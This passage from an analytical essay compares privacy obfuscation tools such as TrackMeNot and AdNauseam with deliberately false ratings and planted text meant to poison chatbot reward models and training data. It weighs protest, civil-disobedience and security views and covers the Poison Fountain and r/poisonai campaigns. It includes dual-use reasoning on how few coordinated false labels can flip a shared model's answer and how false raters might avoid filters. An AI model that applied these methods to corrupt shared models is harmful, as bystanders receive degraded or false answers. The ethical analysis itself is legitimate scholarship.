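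Peddinti and Saxena also gave the search engine two months of unobfuscated history, while Zhang and colleagues assume that the tracker has none and suggest that users could ask companies to delete any they hold. Someone who installs Harpo after years of ordinary browsing may therefore get less protection than it gave in the tests.

### One person's profile and everyone's model

These studies measured search classifiers, interest lists and advertisers' bids. None trained a reward model on the decoys, so their percentages can't be used to predict how much false ratings would change a chatbot. Some of the reasoning, however, applies to both problems.

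Obfuscation succeeds when a company's beliefs about one person become less reliable, while an attack on a reward model succeeds when a model that many people share learns something false. The 300 aimed decoys in the example could hide one user's illness. But if 10,000 people made 100 searches each, those decoys would be only 0.03% of the data and would barely affect a model of what people search for. The 15 coordinated labels in the earlier example changed the shared model's answer, but each person supplied only one label, which would hardly alter that person's profile.

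Decoys can add up when many people use the same tool. If 1% of users sent ten decoys with every real search, 9% of all searches would be decoys. With TrackMeNot's default news feeds, many of those decoys would be about the same subjects, so a shared model might overestimate how much people care about the news. Giving every user equal total weight would cut the decoys' share to about 0.9%.

In both settings, noise does the least damage when it follows a known pattern. The formula that recovers the illness from scattered decoys works like the correction for randomly flipped labels. Aimed decoys are more like the false data in Charikar and colleagues' work, where the learner can narrow the possible answers to a short list but needs outside information to choose the right one. An observer could use a record of a pharmacy purchase to identify which of the six topics was real, just as a developer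 could use a few trusted labels to decide which group of labelers to believe.

An obfuscating user benefits if the observer cannot choose from that list, so a search engine that spread its guesses over six topics would give the user the protection they sought. Someone trying to steer a chatbot usually has to do more than create doubt, because the learner must accept the false labels. In the earlier example, a developer who hedged against error would have cut the chatbot's use of the false answer from 85% to about 55%, denying the attackers most of what they wanted.

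### Detecting decoys and filtering ratings

Peddinti and Saxena's classifiers needed examples of both the user's real searches and TrackMeNot's decoys. Filters for ratings also need reliable examples, as the SafetyMix tests showed when every hard unsafe message in the data had a false label. A company with a long record of someone's honest ratings would be more likely to notice if that person started giving false ones. If the person had given false ratings from the start, new false ratings could look normal compared with their record.

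The very low error rate on decoy searches probably does not carry over to ratings. TrackMeNot's searches come from software that draws on news feeds, so their wording can reveal their origin. A thumbs-down has no wording, and the same person can give both honest and false ones from the same device. Peddinti and Saxena's result is more relevant to automated accounts that both write prompts and rate the replies.

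Detection also has different consequences for people seeking privacy and people trying to steer a chatbot. Howe and Nissenbaum note that if an ad network recognizes an AdNauseam user and discards all their clicks, the user has escaped profiling, although the decoys no longer pollute the network's wider data. This outcome could therefore suit both the company and anyone who only wanted privacy. People trying to steer a chatbot would lose all their influence if a filter discarded their feedback, and so would any honest users whose feedback it discarded by mistake.

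Experiments on reward models could also adapt Degeling and Herrmann's comparison visit. Two reward models trained on different samples of honest ratings will differ somewhat, so training a second model on a fresh honest sample would show how much of the change after an attack was ordinary variation.

### Who bears the cost

Harpo adds little overhead. With one decoy in every ten pages, it raised processor use by 5.3% and memory use by 3.9%, and pages took 0.2 seconds longer to load. Users may also get less relevant ads, but they can limit this by choosing interests for Harpo to leave unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues set it to preserve 5 of 20 interests, the average number of changes to those five fell from 0.71 to 0.12, while the other 15 changed slightly more.

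Advertisers bear some of the cost. In the main test, Harpo raised the average bid by $1.53 per 1,000 views, so an advertiser who paid the full bid would waste about 0.15 cents each time a user saw an unwanted ad.

With false ratings, more of the harm falls on other users, who share the resulting chatbot and can't see why it changed. The amount of harm depends on how people disguise their preferences. As with the flipped labels earlier, random ratings would narrow the gap between two answers without changing which one ranks higher, but ratings that all favor the same answer could reverse the result.

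Random ratings would also give these users little privacy. A random thumbs-up on a ChatGPT reply would disguise the user's opinion, but the conversation could still be used for training. To hide what they talk about, users would have to hold decoy conversations and rate those too, which would add more false data to the training data for the model that everyone uses.

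## Attack or oversight

False feedback can leave other people with a worse system. Strikes and boycotts also burden bystanders, yet many people accept them as fair ways to pressure a company. Security specialists, privacy scholars and researchers who study protest disagree about whether misleading a learning system can be fair in the same way.

### Control without permission

Security specialists usually treat false training data as an attack. In the IBM explainer *What is data poisoning?*, Krantz and Jonker define the term as a type of cyberattack in which "threat actors" manipulate training data. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) considers data corruption as a military strategy that could also have serious consequences for civilians.

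The case for this view is that the attacker's reasons make no difference to other users. Someone who secretly trains a shared chatbot to give a false answer controls what strangers read, and those strangers never agreed to this, can't see that it happened and can't remove the person responsible. If the model in the planted-news experiment had been a public service, an investor who sold shares because of its false story would have lost the same amount whether the attacker wanted to profit or to embarrass the company.

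TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* presents AI systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies as the greatest concern, since they often use narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. One of its examples is a medical assistant that gives excellent advice on every condition but one. The article warns of a possible harm and describes no case in which protesters' data reached such a system.

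Lack of permission cannot be the whole objection to false ratings, because users did not authorize the company's choices about which answers to reward either. Sincere ratings also change what strangers read, sometimes for the worse, as Meta's experience with heart emoji showed. A false rating differs because it deceives the company, which asked what the user thinks. Deception needs a justification, but people sometimes have one, especially when the other side has much more power.

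The usual definitions leave little room for that possibility. Krantz and Jonker's assumes a hostile actor. In *AI poisoning*, a Polish review of these methods, Wilkowski (2026) points out that another company's definition does not mention motives. By contrast, Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, study "technologies of resistance" as a way to restore control to people subject to data collection and algorithmic decisions.

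### Defense for people who cannot refuse

Brunton and Nissenbaum, in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, describe an ordinary day in a large city, when cameras, a phone, a subway pass and loyalty cards record almost everything a person does. In a democracy, people can in theory refuse this tracking, but someone who refused all of it would struggle to get credit or insurance and would have to live far from centers of business. Brunton and Nissenbaum conclude that people who can neither refuse tracking nor set its terms may defend themselves by making their data less reliable.

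In *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*, a Christian Science Monitor interview with both scholars, Nissenbaum gives the example of web search. People have to send Google a query to get an answer, and they have no say in what Google does with the query afterward. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, a political theory of obfuscation, likewise argues that refusal is impractical because so many essential dealings involve data collection.

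*Remain in light*, a review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's work, identifies two philosophical arguments behind their position. One comes from John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its institutions to do as much as possible for the worst off. The argument is that current data practices fail this test, so people may disrupt them. The other comes from Philip Pettit, who held that people are unfree whenever someone can interfere with them at will. On this view, a company that can do whatever it likes with users' ratings dominates those users, even if it never misuses the ratings.

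Brunton and Nissenbaum recommend Go Rando, a tool that picks a user's emotional reactions to Facebook posts at random so that Facebook cannot build an emotional profile of the user. This false feedback favors no particular post, so it harms other users less than a campaign to promote one answer would.

Richards and Hartzog (2017), in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, give the most developed reply. They agree that obfuscation can help people who have no other options, but call it a second-best form of privacy that the weak must take for themselves. They argue that it pollutes the information everyone uses and breeds distrust, including in relationships that might otherwise have worked. They prefer laws that require companies to be honest about their data practices, discreet in using data, careful to protect it and loyal to the people it describes. They also doubt that obfuscation makes people independent,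 since most users have to trust someone else to design and supply their tools.

Google's treatment of AdNauseam, an extension that clicks on ads in the background, supports that last doubt. According to Howe and Nissenbaum, people obtained more than 50,000 copies in about six months, mostly through Google's Chrome store. In January 2017, Google banned the extension without warning. It also blocked manual installation and updates, which locked users out of their own saved data. The extension's ratings and reviews disappeared from the store too.

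When the developers asked for a reason, Google cited the requirement in the store's terms that "an extension should have a single purpose that is clear to users." In a later email, it said that one extension should not both block and hide content. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that AdNauseam has a single purpose, resisting tracking without consent, and that most ad blockers do both but remained in the store. This is the developers' account, and Google may have had other reasons. The cost of decoy clicks to advertisers would have been a more convincing reason than the ones it gave.

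Critics call AdNauseam's decoy clicks fraud. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that the intention to inflate someone's earnings has been critical in court cases about click fraud, whereas AdNauseam's users earn nothing. They reject a broader definition that covers any click made without real interest, because it would oblige people to click only on ads they like. This answers the charge of fraud well but the charge of harm less well, because an advertiser who pays for a decoy click loses the same amount whether or not the user profits.

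### Data as bargaining power

Defenders of obfuscation emphasize self-protection, but Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) focus on power in *Data Leverage*. They regard liking, clicking, rating and posting as a kind of labor that companies depend on. People can use this dependence to demand changes, by threatening to harm a company's technology or by helping a competitor's.

In a data strike, people withhold their data or delete what they have already supplied. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people rights to delete data, but a strike has little effect if the company keeps a model already trained on it. Vincent and colleagues cite one precedent for deleting the model as well. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

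There may be many potential strikers. In a survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, 30% of respondents were already avoiding a company's technology, or using it differently, as a protest. But strikes need many participants, because companies get diminishing returns from additional data. If a model's error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, losing 10% of the data raises the error by only about 5%, and losing half raises it by 41%.

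False data can be far more powerful than withheld data. In the earlier example, 15 people reversed the answer to a question by supplying 0.15% of the labels. Vincent and colleagues count data poisoning as a form of leverage, and point out that most research on it considers only security. However, bargaining works best when each side can stop hurting the other. Strikers can supply data again once the company agrees to their terms, but people who have poisoned a model may be unable to remove what it has learned, even if they stop adding false data.

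A group can also have power over a company without having a good cause. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum complain that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were secretly spamming it to influence chatbots. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the media researcher Robbie Ford says that activists and brands use similar methods, and that people call the result poisoning or a brand campaign depending on their perspective. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that data leverage could benefit some groups more than others. Very active users, whom nobody elected to represent everyone else, have the most influence.

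### Disobedience in secret

Three researchers at Monash University make a more ambitious defense in an essay for The Conversation, which Stuff reprinted as *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026). They argue that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies, with the state's approval, harm people's rights, such as those to privacy, safe work and education. They quote Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system" even though it is illegal by definition.

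Rawls attached a condition that the essay does not discuss. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, intended to change the law or government policy. The protester addresses the majority's sense of justice, as a speaker would, and acts openly, gives fair notice and accepts the legal consequences.

An anonymous false rating fails this test because the company does not know that anyone is protesting and the public cannot weigh the protester's reasons. But if the protester announced which ratings were false, the company could easily discard them. Howe and Nissenbaum faced the same problem with AdNauseam, since trackers can discard users' data if they detect the tool, but the protest goes unnoticed if they don't. AdNauseam's adjustable click rate lets each user choose between being noticed and blending in.

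One partial solution is to be open about the campaign but not about each act. Organizers can publish their aims, demands and methods without listing the accounts involved. Howe argues in *Surveillance Countermeasures* that a company can filter one person's false data far more easily than data from tens of thousands of people, so a large campaign might survive the publicity. Another partial solution is to disclose the acts afterward. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that lawbreakers who act without warning can still count as open if they soon acknowledge what they did and explain why.

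A defender of secrecy could also drop the claim that the disobedience is civil. Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), argues that covert lawbreaking is sometimes justified even though it isn't civil disobedience. Her argument fits some of the Monash researchers' examples better than Rawls's account does. The hotel workers they mention, who put salt in sugar bowls, were committing sabotage that spoiled guests' coffee. Rosa Parks, whom they also cite, fits Rawls's account because she refused to give up her bus seat in full view and accepted arrest.

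It is unclear whether false feedback breaks the law. The essay in Stuff suggests that US or UK computer crime laws may apply, and that poisoning would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional damage to a computer "without authorization", and its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data. The UK's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorized acts meant to make a program work less well or data less reliable.

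Both laws therefore depend on authorization. A company that shows everyone a thumbs-down button has invited them to press it, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the invitation covers only honest ratings. People who post false text on their own websites have a simpler defense, since the company chose to copy it. The EU's AI Act instead puts the burden on the companies that provide high-risk systems, and calls for them to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

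### Two campaigns against training text

Two campaigns from 2026 show how broadly people apply these arguments. Both target the text that AI systems learn from or look up, rather than ratings, so they provide little evidence of how false ratings would affect a reward model.

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted training data to AI companies' web crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants to "inflict damage" on such systems. An unnamed insider said that the project's members work for major US AI companies. A week after the launch, when Landymore wrote the article, it was unclear how many websites would join or how easily AI companies could filter out the data.

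The project is open about its aim, but a company could satisfy it only by giving up the technology. The insider argued that regulation cannot stop AI because the technology has already spread around the world, and that only weapons are left. But this reasoning also counts against the project's weapon, since corrupting future training data would not remove the models that people already have.

The Reddit forum r/poisonai has had a more visible effect. It also dates from January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature showed users a false claim that President Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the claim from a joke on the forum to the site WKNA49 News, which presented it as fact.

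According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The answer cited web pages, so the software probably found the story during the search. The incident is good evidence that the forum's jokes can reach a search tool, but it doesn't show that they changed what any model had learned.

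Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames both the activists and the company, which had been attracting users by offering search without AI. Reddit took no action against the forum, r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the site bans AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, but said the forum is "clearly satire". The satire is clear to people who read the forum, but someone who asked a search engine whether the president was dead never saw the forum and had no reason to suspect a joke.

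A journalist whom Schneier quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data* exposed the same weakness with less risk by publishing an entirely false web page about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. The real reporters it named had given permission, and nobody was likely to make an important decision based on the claims. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating them, and the journalist then explained publicly how it had happened.

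Even some people who sympathize with the protesters' grievances doubt that poisoning helps. Wilkowski says it isn't resistance, because most attacks reach few people and companies eventually fix the weakness. AI tools threaten creative workers by becoming better and more efficient, and small attacks don't stop that improvement. Wilkowski argues that an attack would work only if it made AI useless for at least some critical purposes, but TechRadar expects attacks on those uses to hurt bystanders most. The Monash researchers also admit that poisoning could worsen the harms the protesters oppose, because people trust AI systems too much and may believe the corrupted answers.

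This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to damage AI in general, but less so for people with a limited demand, such as a change to one feature. They can succeed without making the whole system worse, and they can stop once the company agrees.

### When false feedback counts as oversight

Oversight is a check on power that reaches the people responsible, that they can answer, and that someone can correct if it is mistaken. Newspaper investigations and outside audits fit this definition. A false rating can fit it only under certain conditions.

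If the check has to reach the people responsible, the protest should put pressure on whoever made the decision and can change it. It must be open enough that they know it is happening and what would end it, so that they can respond. The protest should also be proportionate, because a small and reversible one does less damage if the protesters are wrong about the facts. From a security perspective, harm to third parties matters too, since they have no say in the dispute. Brunton and Nissenbaum ask people who build obfuscation tools whether another method could achieve the same aim with fewer drawbacks. Anyone who gives false feedback should likewise consider alternatives such as a complaint, an opt-out or an audit.

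People who only want to protect themselves, and who place almost no burden on others, don't have to announce what they're doing or make demands to justify it. Openness matters more when people burden others or claim to act on their behalf.

The listener who withholds likes from songs they enjoy, to avoid a feed full of one artist, is clearly acting legitimately. The service loses a little information, and listeners with similar tastes may get slightly worse recommendations, but users have no obligation to give a company likes, and withholding them is the mildest method available short of leaving. It isn't oversight, though, because no one at the company will learn why the likes are missing. It would become a data strike if many listeners did it together and said what they wanted.

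An AdNauseam user has a harder case to make. The tool spares sites that promise not to track visitors, so its clicks target the practice its developers oppose, and they have published both its code and its purpose. But advertisers pay for clicks, and the site and the ad network share the payment, so an undetected decoy click can enrich the companies that do the tracking. The protest therefore works only indirectly. The developers hope the decoys will create enough mistrust to make advertisers change their behavior.

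Someone who only wants privacy can also use an ordinary ad blocker, so self-defense justifies blocking ads but not clicking on them. The clicks have to be justified as protest or as protection for other people. They protect other people only if they confuse the trackers, and evidence on whether they do is limited. Schneier (2019), in *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool*, doubts that random noise hides much, though he thinks it might be enough against commercial surveillance. The most defensible version is therefore an open protest by someone who clicks at a modest rate and is willing to have trackers discard their data.

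The effect of coordinated ratings depends more on how people organize them. Suppose a chatbot company starts showing ads beside its replies. Two thousand users announce that they want an ad-free option and that for one week they will give a thumbs-down to every reply with an ad, including good ones. Their protest has the right target, a clear demand and an end date. But a reward model that receives only the text of the replies can't account for the ads. If the ads mostly appear beside shopping advice, the model may learn to give good shopping advice low scores, and everyone else will get worse answers.

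The campaigners should therefore try complaints and a ratings strike first. If those fail, a short campaign of false ratings could still be a legitimate form of pressure, provided the advice at stake is about headphones and not medicine. The company would know what the ratings meant and could respond, remove them from training, or both. If a competitor secretly paid 2,000 people to give the same ratings, the records might look identical, but it would be an attack because the company would have nobody to answer and the public could not judge the competitor's reasons.

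A person who plants false financial news fails every test. The harm falls on readers who act on the news, and neither they nor the company know that it is meant as a demonstration. The damage could spread before anyone notices, and correcting the model would not return an investor's money. Someone who wants to prove that ratings can corrupt a chatbot could report the weakness privately, test a model that nobody else uses, or follow the journalist's example by using a harmless claim and disclosing it promptly. Good intentions would not excuse using a harmful claim when a harmless one would prove the same thing.

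### What designers owe in return

A company has good reason to keep false ratings out of training, even when the raters have a just complaint, because other users shouldn't get worse answers over a dispute about ads. But a filter that removes sabotage may also remove protest, and if the company never looks at what the filter discards, it won't know that anyone objected.

The company can avoid this by separating the feedback that trains the model from the feedback its staff read. In the example, if each of the 2,000 campaigners gives ten false ratings, a filter might drop all 20,000 from training. Staff could still examine the sudden rise in thumbs-downs beside ads, count the people involved and publish a reply. The protest would no longer affect the chatbot, but it would still inform the company. Campaigners might object that a company can ignore a message more easily than a damaged product.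 They would be right, so someone with the authority to change things needs to respond to complaints.

User-level filters need a record of each person's feedback, so they can also increase the surveillance that drives people to obfuscation. Howe and Nissenbaum ask whether a tracker that detects an AdNauseam user will discard that person's data forever or keep watching in case they stop using the tool. A company that filters ratings faces the same choice. To limit this surveillance, it could store a score instead of the full history, delete old records, and promise not to use the data for anything else.

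Users also need a way to object without sharing more data. Because rating a ChatGPT response can add the whole conversation to the training data, a person who wants to report a bad answer about an illness has to weigh the report against their privacy. A rating sent without the conversation would teach the model less, but it would remove one reason to lie or stay silent.

Google's ban on AdNauseam suggests that a fair process should include advance notice, a specific reason, a chance to appeal, and access to one's own data during the dispute. Ratings need a simpler process, since a company can't hold a hearing for each one. It could tell users that it filters feedback and let them contest a decision to ignore all of theirs. Telling them exactly which pattern triggered the filter would help real attackers, so the company could give those details to an outside auditor instead. The auditor could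 check a sample of the discarded ratings for honest minority opinions, which filters based on agreement tend to remove.

These measures would also make false ratings harder to justify as protest. Richards and Hartzog regard obfuscation as a last resort for people who have been betrayed, and a company that answers complaints, honors opt-outs and submits to audits leaves fewer people in that position. If no one reads a company's complaint form, the company can still call false ratings an attack, but it can't fairly tell the people who gave them that they should have complained.
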